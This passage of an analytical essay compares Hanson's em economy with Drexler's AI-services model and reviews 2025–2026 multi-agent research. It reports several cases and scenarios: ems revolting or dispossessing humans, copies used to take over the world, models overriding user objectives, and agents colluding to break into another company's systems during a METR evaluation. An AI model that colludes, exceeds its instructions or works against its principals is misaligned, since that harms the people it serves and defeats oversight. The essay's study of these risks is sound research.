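Suppose a water company can buy leak detection for $1 million, plus $200,000 to write the contract and check the work. Doing it internally costs $1.05 million, plus $300,000 to manage the staff. Buying is cheaper, at $1.2 million against $1.35 million. Now suppose AI does the work at the same basic cost. Contracts and checks fall to $150,000, while managing the work internally falls to $50,000 because there are no staff to motivate. Doing it internally is now cheaper, at $1.1 million against $1.15 million. If contracts and checks then fell to $75,000, buying would be cheaper again. The history of human firms therefore can't show whether companies using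 AI would buy services or do the work internally, because AI changes the costs of both.

In his comparison, Hanson also confuses who owns a system with how its makers design it. One giant company could run thousands of separate services, and ten small companies could each sell a general agent. Competition between those ten might reassure someone worried about monopoly, but each would still be selling the kind of general agent Shah and Ngo had in mind.

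Before computers, firms had no way to buy less than a whole human mind. A company that needed someone to add up columns of figures had to hire a person who could also write letters and might want higher pay. So most of the history of firms' make-or-buy decisions concerns how many minds to put in one firm, and it offers little evidence about whether a whole mind is the right unit of work.

Hanson's practical advice is sound even if the comparison is weak. He wanted governments to remove rules that encourage large technology firms for reasons other than efficiency, such as taxes that apply to sales between firms but not to work done within a firm. If the leak-detection service paid a 10 per cent tax on its sales, the water company would have one more reason to bring leak detection in-house, whether or not an integrated system worked better.

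### Are Hanson's two arguments consistent?

Hanson defends integrated minds against Bostrom and Alexander, and separate services against Shah and Ngo. The two positions are consistent. On his theory, natural selection had time to integrate the brain, while programmers have to work in modules, so he expects human minds to stay integrated and artificial systems to stay modular. Integrated minds can also trade with one another as separate parties, as people do, so valuing integration within a mind doesn't commit him to one system that does everything.

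The theory is most doubtful where it treats AI as something programmers write. In machine learning, developers choose a general design and an objective, and training adjusts the connections. Ngo suggested that progress in AI may come largely from semi-random search with a lot of computing, much as evolution produced human intelligence. If training can integrate an artificial network as well as natural selection integrated the brain, Hanson's case for whole minds becomes a case for general AI agents. These agents could do the tangled work he reserves for ems without anyone having to scan a brain. Hanson's observation that trained systems have structure doesn't rule this out, since brains have plenty of structure too.

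Even if training can't do this, Hanson's theory supports Drexler only in part. It favours separate services for tasks such as monitoring and drafting, but integrated minds for strategy and management. Drexler also leaves strategy to minds, but only human ones. When people become too slow or too expensive for that work, Hanson would give it to ems, while Drexler would still want a person to make the final choice.

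## From 2019: Why the two pictures rate the dangers differently

Hanson and Drexler both reject the runaway-machine scenario, but they worry about very different dangers. The dangers Hanson describes come mostly from adding a new population, the ems, to the world. People lose their wages, and those without assets depend on charity. Humans become a slow minority who rely on the ems' courts to protect their property. The transition could also be rough, since in Hanson's view farming and industry spread when the few groups that adopted them converted or displaced everyone else. Ems could be victims too, and Hanson expects most of them to fear mind theft.

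Drexler devotes a section of *Reframing Superintelligence* to the "ample risks" of services. Bad actors could order a harmful service as easily as a city orders a bridge. Other services could be disruptive or addictive. Services that develop AI could help someone build a dangerous general agent. Linked services might also start to behave like an agent although nobody designed them to, and Drexler wants more research on how to avoid this.

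Hanson worries mainly about what workers might do or suffer, and Drexler about what people might do with powerful tools. Several differences between the two economies could explain this. One way to test each explanation is to change the feature it relies on, leave the rest alone, and see which dangers remain.

### Workers with interests of their own

Unlike a translation service, an em lawyer wants pay, friends and a retirement. If employers could select ems without ambitions, as Caplan expects, humans would probably stay in charge and much of Hanson's list would no longer apply. Much of the list would also apply to services if they acquired lasting aims.

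Hanson thinks people can manage workers with their own interests, because they always have. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson 2019) makes this argument against Paul Christiano, who had described an AI catastrophe without any sudden leap. Christiano argued that machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure over short periods. A system can learn by trial and error how to make Bob vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should. As such systems spread, companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security. Systems that seek influence might also become entrenched. Eventually an automated company might steal the money it controls, or many systems might fail together irreversibly.

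Hanson treats this as a claim about the principal-agent problem. A client has to pay an agent for its work, and an agent who knows or does things the client can't see may collect extra, which economists call an agency rent. Suppose a fund manager makes $1 million a year for a client and keeps $100,000 of it as rent. If an AI manager makes twice as much, Hanson expects by default that the rent doubles too, so the client's share rises from $900,000 to $1.8 million. The client is worse off only if the AI keeps more than $1.1 million. Christiano's catastrophe requires rents or failures to grow much faster than the gains, and Hanson knew of no support for this in the economic literature.

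Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when their actions are hidden, results are noisy, each agent is unusual, or agents can easily coordinate. They haven't found that cleverer agents are harder to manage, other things being equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, yet predict only modest losses. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better with stupid advisers.

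In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Carlier and Davidson answered that principal-agent models rarely include agents who are more intelligent than the people they work for. The models are also brittle, and agency rents measure only part of what could go wrong. In textbook models, a perfectly rational agent usually has an employer who knows what the agent could do and can write a contract to cover it. A twelve-year-old employer who had never heard of forgery couldn't write a contract forbidding it. Contracts also need courts to enforce them, and audits and courts can restrain human agents partly because auditors and judges are about as capable as the people they investigate. If AI systems were far more capable than any human, people would need other AI systems to do the investigating.

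History doesn't settle whether a gap in ability is what makes delegation dangerous. Regents have deposed child monarchs, but advisers have also deposed adult emperors, so the danger may have another source. And because every monarch's advisers have been human, history has no example of a gap larger than can exist between two people.

Christiano replied that he hadn't been describing an agency problem, and this reply baffled Hanson. In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that without an agency problem, the remaining worry was about the redistribution of wealth, which any large social change can cause.

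AI systems can also fail their clients without wanting pay. Phelps and Ranson's *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), whose abstract appears in a comment under Hanson's post, tested the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a simple online shopping task in which they acted for someone else. Both sometimes overrode that person's objectives. Phelps and Ranson point out that the user of a model is seldom the one who trained it, so a model may follow its developer's aims at the user's expense. A single shopping task can't show how large the losses would be, but it suggests that Drexler's clients would have a principal-agent problem with the firms behind their services, even if the services had no interests of their own.

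Hanson had a separate reason not to worry yet. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and he compared early work on its dangers to asking people in the year 1000 to prevent nuclear war. He told AI Impacts that engineers can list the ways a power plant might fail once they have a design, but not from an abstract idea of a power plant. Until there was a design, he thought, ten or a hundred people thinking about the problem would be enough. By his own reasoning, more work is warranted now that companies have built AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) applies principal-agent theory and the law of agency to these systems, which browse the internet independently and increasingly serve as assistants and virtual coworkers.

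### Would copies act together?

Hanson lists agents who can easily coordinate among those who are hard to manage, and copies of one mind might coordinate better than any group in history. Carl Shulman, who studies AI risk, made this argument about copies in 2008, in the debate that followed Hanson's post *Emulations Go Foom*. He imagined a government that scans only loyal experts, tests their copies' loyalty exhaustively, and regularly restores the copies from saved versions. Some copies run its weapons and watch its population, while others work on making ems more efficient. In this scenario, the government is safe from rebellion and soon strong enough to control the rest of the world. Hanson replied that profit-seeking firms would choose people for their sanity and earning power, that such people are unlikely to be fanatically loyal, and that even twins fight.

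Shulman then considered Hanson's own scenario. Suppose a server farm runs millions of programmers copied from one woman, Alice. A new programming language replaces the one she knows, and copies of Bob, who has learned the new one, do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay their rent, so the owner will evict them, which ends their lives. Shulman doubted that millions of closely related people would accept this quietly. Other ems expecting the same fate might join them, and together they could use politics or force to take what they needed from the owners of capital. Owners are safe only if ems obey even when obedience means death, but a government could use ems that obedient to take over the world.

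Human owners would be an obvious target. Shulman argued that groups usually have selfish reasons to spare outsiders, such as being able to trade with or tax them, but that some of these reasons disappear when the outsiders' work is worth less than their upkeep. He claimed that most genocides of the past century involved taking the property of an unusually prosperous minority. Ems could also dispossess humans without violence by voting to divide all income equally, since each share might pay for an em's hardware but not for a human's food.

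Hanson answered that ordinary people in poor societies have accepted starvation, slavery and the killing of the old, mostly without totalitarian rule. He also listed ways to prevent revolts. Owners could fit hardware with devices that disable it, introduce new versions slowly so that rebels have no obvious moment to act, or train each clan for several trades so that it survives the loss of one. They could also let another copy of Alice own the hardware and switch it off. Lenders might have to promise ems a slow retirement, but Hanson thought em cultures that avoided such promises and still had few revolts would have a competitive advantage. That would weaken his case for human property, which relies partly on retired ems needing the same legal protection. But slow retirement costs so little that the advantage might be small.

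Shulman's 2010 paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* explains why copies might come to trust one another more over time. He calls a group of related ems a superorganism if each is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims. Such a group can save an em at its most alert, run a fresh copy for every short task and delete it afterwards. It can also try out teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best pupil. Ems who object to deletion can't use these methods, so they would lose their work to those who accept it. Even a selfish em has a reason to encourage loyalty among its copies. If it will have two successors and cares equally about both, it will want them to care equally about each other.

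Shulman saw benefits in this as well as dangers. A state could assign a trusted copy to watch each resident and use these copies to enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Rival states could send joint inspection teams into each other's weapons laboratories and then restore the inspectors from versions saved before the visit, so that they took no military secrets home. He concluded that superorganisms would make it easier for a world government with bad values to take power, but also easier to stop ruinous competition among ems.

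In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson observes that shared values are common on small scales and rare on large ones. The parts of a brain share values more than the members of a family do, and a firm's staff share them more than a nation's citizens do. Keeping values the same is difficult because parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, and their values may change along with their skills. Constantly resetting copies would avoid this but would also erase what they learn. People can already coordinate without shared values, through property, contracts and trade. An em could agree before copying that a copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for itself. Selecting ems who accept such terms would be much less demanding than selecting ems devoted to a group.

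This is a good answer to the idea that one superorganism would rule the world, but a weaker one to the worry that a much smaller group could take everything from human owners. Hanson accepts that all the workers in a trade might be copies of one em, and that these copies would find it somewhat easier to coordinate. If a single clan supplied a city's police, or a few clans supplied its judges, they could ignore human property titles without controlling any other city. His point about contracts also shows only that ems would want property law among themselves. Whether they would extend it to humans depends on how closely the two groups' claims are tied together in the same courts and markets. *Superintelligence 18* says people with some capital would do quite well unless others steal it or artfully manoeuvre it away, and rates these risks as not very large. Shulman argues that both become more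 likely when the possible thieves are copies of each other.

### Law between agents or limits on tasks

In a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the argument to any intelligent program that is cheap to copy, which would include Drexler's services as well as ems.

Drexler and Shulman recommend nearly the same technique for opposite purposes. Shulman's superorganism restores its members from saved versions to keep them loyal to one another, while Drexler would reset services after each problem to make it harder for them to conspire. A reset erases what a worker has learned since it was saved but preserves the aims it had then. If the saved version cares only about translating the text in front of it, a million copies have nothing to conspire about. But if it has aims beyond the task, resetting it preserves them.

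That is why Hanson and Drexler look for safety in different places. Ems already have aims, so Hanson relies on law to make agents with different aims respect one another's property. Drexler relies on limiting what each service is built to do, what it can see and what resources it gets. Those limits can fail when services combine. In Drexler's account, a system can have a tendency to gain resources without having a will, much as a plant grows towards light. Suppose a cloud company gives more computing time to whichever services attract the most use. After a few years, the surviving services will be good at attracting use, although none of them was trying to grow.

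Scott Alexander was unsure whether the limits would hold. In his 2019 *Book Review* of Drexler's report, he described the failures Drexler expects as relatively mild, such as a fault that slips through testing and crashes a plane. Drexler was more concerned about misuse by criminals and enemy armies, or something like an infinitely addictive social network. Alexander noticed that Drexler spends little space on these dangers and seems to hope that ordinary institutions, or well-meaning people with equally good services, will deal with them. If someone built a hostile agent, other services might detect it, plan a response and design weapons to use against it.

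Alexander had three doubts about keeping services free of agency:

- Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to require general common sense. Drexler thinks a system with that ability could still be a service.
- Developers might train a general reasoner in simulated worlds, in a process rather like the evolution that produced humans. Drives like those of an agent could develop before anyone noticed.
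- People and animals constantly choose what to look at, what to read and whom to ask, according to their goals. A system that can't make such choices may eventually lose to one that can.

He reached no firm conclusion. One reader suggested watching for systems that keep learning while in use and that model themselves as part of the world, and expected financial trading programs to be the first such systems. David Krueger, who was studying the question for his doctorate, replied that feedback from the world doesn't by itself give a system the goal of influencing it. Developers could build "myopic" systems, which optimize only for immediate results. Krueger still considered accidental agency an extremely important possibility, though a hypothetical one.

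### Who chooses the strategy

Drexler expects people to keep making the strategic decisions, which helps explain why bad actors come up so often in his account. A service that carries out whatever task a client sets can do harm if the client wants it to. In the em economy, a malicious human would matter less and the danger would come from what ems decide, because ems would make most of the important decisions and humans would be too slow to direct them.

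If services took over strategy too, human misuse would become a smaller share of the danger, and Drexler's economy would have more of the problems that Hanson describes. Alexander expected some pressure in this direction. He imagined a service that studies past attempts to make paperclips and suggests plans for a person to review, raising output by perhaps 10 per cent. An agent free to find its own methods might do much better, so someone would eventually want to build one. Alexander wrote that he didn't understand why Drexler disagrees. Drexler's answer is that a client can pick from several plans. This works for choices a client can understand, such as which of three bridges to build, but less well for a trading strategy that earns money only because it reacts to events nobody foresaw.

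Christiano's argument, which Alexander saw as close in spirit to Drexler's own concerns, also applies when people keep the final say. If services are much better at raising a website's clicks than at giving its users something of value, an owner who wants clicks gains more from AI than one who wants to do some good. Both owners are in control, but the first owner's website will probably grow faster.

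### Whose welfare counts

The em economy could be a triumph or a disaster, depending on whether ems have experiences that matter and whether those experiences are good. Suppose it contains eight billion humans and a trillion ems. If ems feel nothing, only the humans' welfare is at stake. If ems have lives worth living, they account for most of the good in the world, even if humans do badly. If ems' lives are miserable, the prosperity of a human minority does little to make up for it.

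Hanson says he is making a forecast rather than an ethical claim. Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". The complaint has some merit, because Hanson defends the em economy when others call it horrifying. In the 2008 debate, he expected developers to try many ways of running emulations more cheaply and to check whether the ems stayed sane. Yudkowsky objected that an economist should at least mention it when a company's plan involves torture and murder. Hanson replied that such experiments were not obviously unethical if the em had volunteered.

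Hanson gave a similar answer about evictions, arguing that if people who don't yet exist could take part in the bargain, they would prefer a chance at a short life to no life at all. Shulman pointed out that they can't. Hanson himself had written that when people make deals to get what they want, those who already exist and have power do better than those who don't. Consent before copying partly meets this objection, since the original can agree on terms for a copy who will share her memories, but the copy still has to live with those terms and can't renegotiate them.

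Drexler's economy largely avoids the question as long as services aren't persons. If some of them turned out to be conscious, his list of dangers would need another entry, because clients would be creating and ending millions of minds for tasks such as translating documents. The services could otherwise stay the same, which suggests that moral status does more to explain disagreements about how bad a future is than disagreements about who will control it.

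### How fast events move

If ems ran only at human speed, human wages would still collapse, because the collapse depends on the cost of copying ems. But people would have time to notice a hostile coalition, change the law or move their money. Yudkowsky doubted that ems would put up with human owners for more than a week of human time. An em running at the typical speed would experience that week as about nineteen years, which is long enough for a political movement to form and win power.

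Shulman thought the early stages could be just as fast, and gave a simple model of a project whose ems do research on making ems more efficient:

rate at which research accumulates = hardware × researchers per unit of hardware

Research in turn raises the number of ems each unit of hardware can run. If that number grows in proportion to the research already done, the stock of research doubles at regular intervals, and ten times as much hardware makes those intervals a tenth as long. Growth slows if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Shulman argued that a government could overcome this slowdown by quickly giving the project a large part of the country's server farms.

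Hanson expected the easy improvements to run out. He also denied that a project gains a special advantage from using its own cheap ems, because it gives up the income from renting them out, and rivals with money can pay for research too. Shulman answered that rivals couldn't buy the same research while only the leader knew how to make affordable ems. Their disagreement depends on how long the leader can keep that secret. Hanson thought human projects leak a lot, while Shulman thought militaries often keep secrets for months. In six months, each em running at the typical speed could do 500 years of work.

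Research could also accelerate sharply in Drexler's economy, but people would still have to say what they want before services could act. This delay protects people only while clients tolerate it. A government that expected a rival's services to finish a weapon first would have a strong reason to shorten the delay.

### Losses that nobody chooses

In 2020 the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe gave Hanson's ems and Drexler's services as examples of an "ecology" of many different AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. He presented this alongside the scenario that many people who worry about AI imagine, in which one or a few superintelligent agents far surpass everyone else. He noted that in Hanson's version, machines displace humans economically without a single moment when a superintelligence takes over.

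Dafoe thought discussions of AI risk focused too much on misuse and accidents, where a more careful or better-motivated person could have prevented the harm. He added structural risks, which come from how a technology changes everyone's situation. For example, the combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, and it is hard to blame any one person or group for these. AI might make nuclear deterrence less stable by improving the sensors that find hidden weapons, or shift power between countries so fast that they fight over the new balance.

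Value erosion, one of Dafoe's structural risks, could affect both economies. Under intense competition, developers may give up some safety to get ahead, and Dafoe argued that people can lose anything they value in the same way if it lowers their performance. In Hanson's economy, a clan whose members spend an hour a day on music needs more hardware for the same work and may lose its jobs to a clan whose members don't. In Drexler's, a design firm that lets residents discuss every bridge may lose contracts to one that only needs one official to approve it. Music and public debate could disappear this way even if no one wanted them to. Dafoe thought most of what people value would disappear in the em scenario unless it helped ems compete.

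Hanson accepts much of this description but doesn't regard it as a special danger of machines. He told AI Impacts that human values have already changed enormously and that no generation has controlled its descendants' values. Unless something limits this drift, descendants could eventually hold any values at all, whether they are humans, ems or AI systems. He expects the first AIs to fit human purposes because people will build them for their own use, and to drift later, as human cultures do. Even if he is right, the speed of the drift may matter. If values drift as far in two years of em time as they did over the last two thousand years of human history, people alive at the start would have to live with the results.

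Hanson still dismissed the runaway scenario in 2023, after language models had improved. Drexler expects people to keep making the strategic choices. Competition between states is one of the pressures most likely to test that expectation, because a government can't safely slow down unless it can verify that its rivals have too.

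## 2023–2026: What has been built, and which picture it resembles

Nobody has built an em. The largest brain that researchers have mapped is still the fruit fly's, and a human brain has roughly half a million times as many neurons.

Companies have built general-purpose AI models that fit neither picture exactly. A developer trains one large network on text and other data, then runs many copies of it.

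| Feature | Hanson's ems | Drexler's services | General AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What firms copy | A trained person | A program for one task | One model that does many tasks |
| How it learns | Each copy learns from its own work | Developers pool experience and release a new version | Developers train a new version, and some agents also keep notes |
| How broad it is | As broad as a person | Narrow, though many services together cover everything | Very broad, with uneven ability |
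| What buyers pay for | A worker's time | A finished task | Mostly the amount of use |
| Long tasks | Up to a whole career | Only where the job requires it | Increasingly, when developers run the model as an agent |
| Interests of its own | Yes | None intended | None intended, though agents sometimes exceed their instructions |

General models most resemble ems in how they are copied. Hanson's firms would train one lawyer and run a million copies of her, and an AI company runs copies of one trained model for all its customers. Each copy of the model starts with the same abilities and, much like a spur, keeps no memory of the job afterwards unless someone saves its notes.

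Learning is closer to Drexler's account, since developers improve every copy at once by releasing a new version. Some agents also keep a memory between jobs. *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems* (2026) describes specialist agents that each keep a separate record of their experience and consult it during later tasks. They outperformed the leading alternatives by 1.3 to 3.1 per cent. Agents built on the same model could diverge this way, as members of an em clan do. But a developer could also copy one agent's notes into another, while Hanson's em makers don't understand brains well enough to copy memories between ems.

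The same general model can work as a service when a customer asks it to translate a letter, and as an agent when a developer gives it a goal and some tools.

### Drexler's doubts about a single system

In 2019 Drexler wrote that for AI, "generality is a challenge, not a default". He thought it would be surprising if one network design were best at playing Go, identifying faces and translating English into French. He expected diminishing returns from stretching one system across all of human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what that would mean.

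In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six very different kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Average success of a single agent |
|---|---|
| Common office tasks | 63% |
| Planning how to make objects in the game Minecraft | 57% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 52% |
| Entry-level financial analysis | 35% |
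| Running a computer through typed commands | 34% |
| Finding information across many websites | 32% |

These averages include small models, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The range of work matters more here than the scores. In 2019 a company would have expected to need a separate system for each row, but by 2025 it could use one model for all six.

Drexler himself had cited early evidence that one network could take on several jobs without losing much on each. He described a Google translation network trained on 12 language pairs at once. It had no more adjustable settings than a network for a single pair, yet came "reasonably close" to the best single-pair systems. Sentences with the same meaning also produced similar patterns inside the network, whatever their language.

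His claim about the best design for each task is harder to refute. A general model that can do six kinds of work may still be worse or more expensive at each of them than a system built only for that work.

### Where specialised components still help

Some of the evidence for specialisation comes from robots. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) compares a single control model trained on 100 tasks with a bank of models trained on subsets of those tasks. The single model succeeded 27.2 per cent of the time and the bank 40.6 per cent. Part of the gain may have come from using earlier tests to choose the best model and settings for each task, and the comparison didn't control for computing power.

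The results for language are less favourable to specialists. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) compares specialist language models with generalists of the same basic design and finds that the specialists typically do no better in their own fields. One plausible reason for the difference from robotics is that a robot needs precise movements for each kind of object, whereas much of what a model learns from text is useful in many subjects.

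A specialist model's advantage can also disappear as general models improve. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) sets four tasks in which an agent must decide whether to use a specialist model. In one of them, general models have overtaken the specialist, so the agent should not use it. This complicates Drexler's proposal for matching clients with services. The service closest to a request might no longer be a good choice, so someone would have to keep retesting it against general models.

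Small components can still save money. *Skim* (2026) reports that cheaper models nearly matched the best ones at extracting an answer from a web page when given only the relevant part, but their accuracy fell sharply when given the whole page. A company could therefore use an expensive model for a few difficult steps and cheap ones for the rest. But the savings disappear if the expensive model has to read the whole site to decide which steps are easy.

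*Economy of Minds* (2026) tests specialisation with a market similar to the one Drexler and Miller proposed in 1988. Agents bid in auctions for the right to work on a financial question. One generalist had all four tools for searching company filings and web pages, but most agents had only some of them. Specialists continued to win many auctions, apparently because the generalist's instructions had to cover everything from document formats to accounting checks, while a specialist's could focus on one part of the problem.

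This supports dividing the work, but it doesn't show that each part needs a separately trained model. The specialists differed from the generalist in their tools and instructions, so a firm could build all of them from copies of one general model.

### One agent against a team

If a single model can do every part of a job, a firm still has to decide whether to run one copy or several. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the second, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated one another, and the fourth used both a lead agent and debate. They kept the tools, instructions and total computing budget the same, and tested 260 combinations of model, team and task.

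Teams did far better than single agents at financial analysis. A single agent succeeded 35 per cent of the time, while a team with a lead agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time. One member could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third studied operations, and the lead agent then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one at a time and ran out of steps before it had searched widely enough.

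Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft. The single agent succeeded 57 per cent of the time, teams with a lead agent 28 per cent, and teams whose members worked separately 17 per cent. To make a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third did useful work. Across all six kinds of work, the average effect of using a team was minus 0.3 per cent.

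Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to worsen performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and computer commands. But the statistical effect behind it was no longer significant once they allowed for having only six kinds of task. If the rule is right, better models will make teams of agents less useful for today's work, though clients may respond by giving the teams harder work.

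The evidence for teams is weaker on reading and reasoning tasks. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts, such as the birthplace of the director of a prize-winning film. The single agent and each team had the same allowance of thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model writes while working out an answer. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every allowance except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39 per cent and a debating team 38 per cent.

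A smaller experiment tested a common division of labour, with one agent to plan, one to act and one to criticise. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared this team with a single agent on household tasks in a text-based world. The team succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time and the single agent 75.4 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The team called the model 1.8 times as often per task, and the critic never changed the acting agent's decisions. All the agents ran on one fairly small model, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

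Many earlier reports of successful teams unfairly compared a team with one answer from one agent, when the same money could have bought several answers and a majority vote. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine studies for this problem. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single answer, the advantage disappeared once the single agent could also answer several times. Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single agents that could answer repeatedly or had an equal budget.

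Results from Choi and colleagues (2025), which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, show how this happens. A single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, and a simple vote on five agents' first answers was right 74.7 per cent of the time. After the agents debated, accuracy fell to 71.5 per cent, which still looks like a benefit of discussion if it is compared only with the single answer.

### Why talking can make a team worse

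Debate helps when wrong agents learn from right ones, and harms when right agents give in to wrong ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi puts this into a simple formula. Let a be the chance that an agent with a wrong answer corrects it during a round of debate, and b the chance that an agent with a right answer abandons it. Debate lowers accuracy whenever the agents start out above

break-even accuracy = a ÷ (a + b)

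Suppose a is 30 per cent and b is 10 per cent. Break-even accuracy is then 75 per cent. If half the agents are right at first, one round raises the share to 60 per cent. If 90 per cent are right at first, the share falls to 84 per cent, because there are few mistakes to correct and many right answers to lose. Better models may therefore gain less from debate even if they are just as good at persuading one another. The formula assumes that neither chance depends on how many agents already agree, which is probably not quite true.

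Communication between agents also takes a lot of compute. If each question is as long as its answer, two rounds of debate among five agents use as much compute as 20 separate answers, because every agent has to read what the other four wrote.

Tran and Kiela give a more general reason from information theory. Let C be everything a single agent has read, M the message it passes to a colleague, and Y the correct answer. Then

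information about Y in C ≥ information about Y in M

A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. An agent that made perfect use of everything it read would therefore do at least as well as a team that shared summaries. Real models overlook things, especially in long or confusing documents, and in those cases a team that filters the material first may do better. Hanson made a similar argument for keeping tangled tasks inside one mind, though he was writing about human minds.

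The argument doesn't apply when no agent has all the evidence. Suppose a bank, a hospital and a tax office each hold one clue, and only the three clues together reveal a fraud. If the law stops them from pooling their files, they have to communicate. Yet in an experiment where each agent saw only part of the evidence, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debating agents did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers. They often failed to share their clues and combine them correctly.

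These experiments bear more directly on ems than on Drexler's services, because the teams consisted mostly of general models with different instructions, rather like copies of one person in different jobs. A better test of the services model would compare a general agent with a large set of separately trained specialists on the same budget, and none of these experiments did that.

### Thousands of copies and the automated firm

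Firms already run far more copies than any of these experiments used. Anthropic's account from September 2026 describes about 30,000 agents running at once. If every agent exchanged messages with every other, there would be about 450 million communicating pairs.

A single conversation on that scale would be hopeless on current evidence. Kim and colleagues found that the number of reasoning steps grows faster than the number of agents:

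steps = 2.72 × (number of agents + 0.5)^1.724

A single agent took about seven steps on average. The formula predicts 69 steps for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten, although it was fitted to small teams and may not hold for larger ones. In tests of web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, though total use kept rising as teams grew. A firm with 30,000 copies would probably do better to give them thousands of separate jobs or organise them into small teams.

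The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects much tighter organisation. In *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025), he argues that people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be and too little to what digital workers can do together. A company could copy its best engineer, including all her skills and unwritten knowledge, and could copy a manager so that one person's judgement reached every team. He imagines copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, working throughout the company and passing what they learn to a central version. It would be worth giving that version an enormous amount of computing because its decisions affect everything else.

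Hanson's clans copy scarce talent too, but his ems can't merge what they know, whereas Patel expects AI workers to be able to. The firm Patel describes therefore combines Hanson's copied workers with Drexler's pooled learning. If merging works well, a large company could use what all its branches know without relying on reports, which would remove one of the main limits on the size of human firms.

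That is a large assumption, because today's agents mostly communicate in written messages, which lose information just as a human manager's summaries do. Kim and colleagues suggest that models might one day exchange their internal states directly, which could change the results. Until then, Patel's central manager would have trouble absorbing the experience of thousands of copies, except when developers trained a new version.

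The same experiments also cast some doubt on his emphasis on the manager. On web research, teams did better with a weaker lead agent and strong workers than with a strong lead and weaker workers. For Anthropic's models, a weak lead with strong workers even beat a team in which everyone was strong, by 42 per cent to 32. This suggests that copying an excellent manager may be worth less than copying excellent staff, though the experiments covered only one kind of task, and choosing a company's strategy is very different from assigning web searches.

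### Drexler's recent case for systems of services

Since general models arrived, Drexler has continued to defend systems made of many parts. In recent essays, including *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, he argues that people expect intelligence to come with drives because every intelligence they have known evolved, and evolution eliminated creatures that failed to preserve themselves. Developers don't have to build AI that way, so he still sees no need to put a superintelligent agent in charge of large projects.

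He has also proposed "large knowledge models", which would keep knowledge in a store that other systems can search. A fairly small model could then look up a fact about bridge steel instead of memorizing it, and people could check where the fact came from. He thinks small models working together could beat large ones on narrow tasks. The web-page results in *Skim* fit this idea, at least once something has found the right part of the page, but the comparisons of specialist and general language models fit it less well.

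The better argument for dividing the work may be that people can inspect the parts. In 2019 Drexler pointed out that a single opaque system still reproduces the structure of a complicated job, but does so internally, where nobody can see it. If separate agents plan a bridge, calculate its loads and criticise the design, an engineer can read the plan and the criticism.

This can also improve accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that teams whose members checked or debated one another's work made 23 per cent fewer factual errors on average, and 31 per cent fewer in financial analysis. But for the same number of tokens, a single agent completed about three times as many tasks as a team with a lead agent. A readable record of the work may therefore make a job several times as expensive, and clients probably won't pay that for something as simple as translating a menu.

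### Bounded tasks and cooperating agents

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents had cooperated in breaking into another company's systems during an evaluation. This casts doubt on Drexler's claim that developers can easily prevent collusion. Drexler expected collusion to be harder among large numbers of AI systems, but numbers offer little protection if the systems are alike, and agents from one developer probably share most of their training.

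Limits on the task didn't prevent the break-in either. Drexler argues that a system with a short, bounded job gains nothing from long-term aims such as accumulating resources, and that developers can train it not to waste effort on them. He may be right about aims, but his argument doesn't cover the means a system uses to finish its job. If a test rewards an agent for solving a problem, breaking into a computer that holds useful information may be the quickest way to solve it, even for an agent with no aims beyond the test.

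Drexler anticipated a version of this danger. He described a system with internet access and a single instruction to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet that a company's shares will fall and then manipulate the news to make them fall. He warned that accidents and abuse remain possible even when people have ways to control a system. The break-in therefore counts against relying on bounded tasks alone, and it strengthens his advice to restrict each system's information, access and memory.

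It also extends Shulman's worry about copies acting together to AI services. His ems shared an interest in avoiding eviction, but AI agents may cooperate without any such interest, simply because they have the same assignment and similar training. Hanson's remedy, property law, would do little to restrain agents that own nothing.

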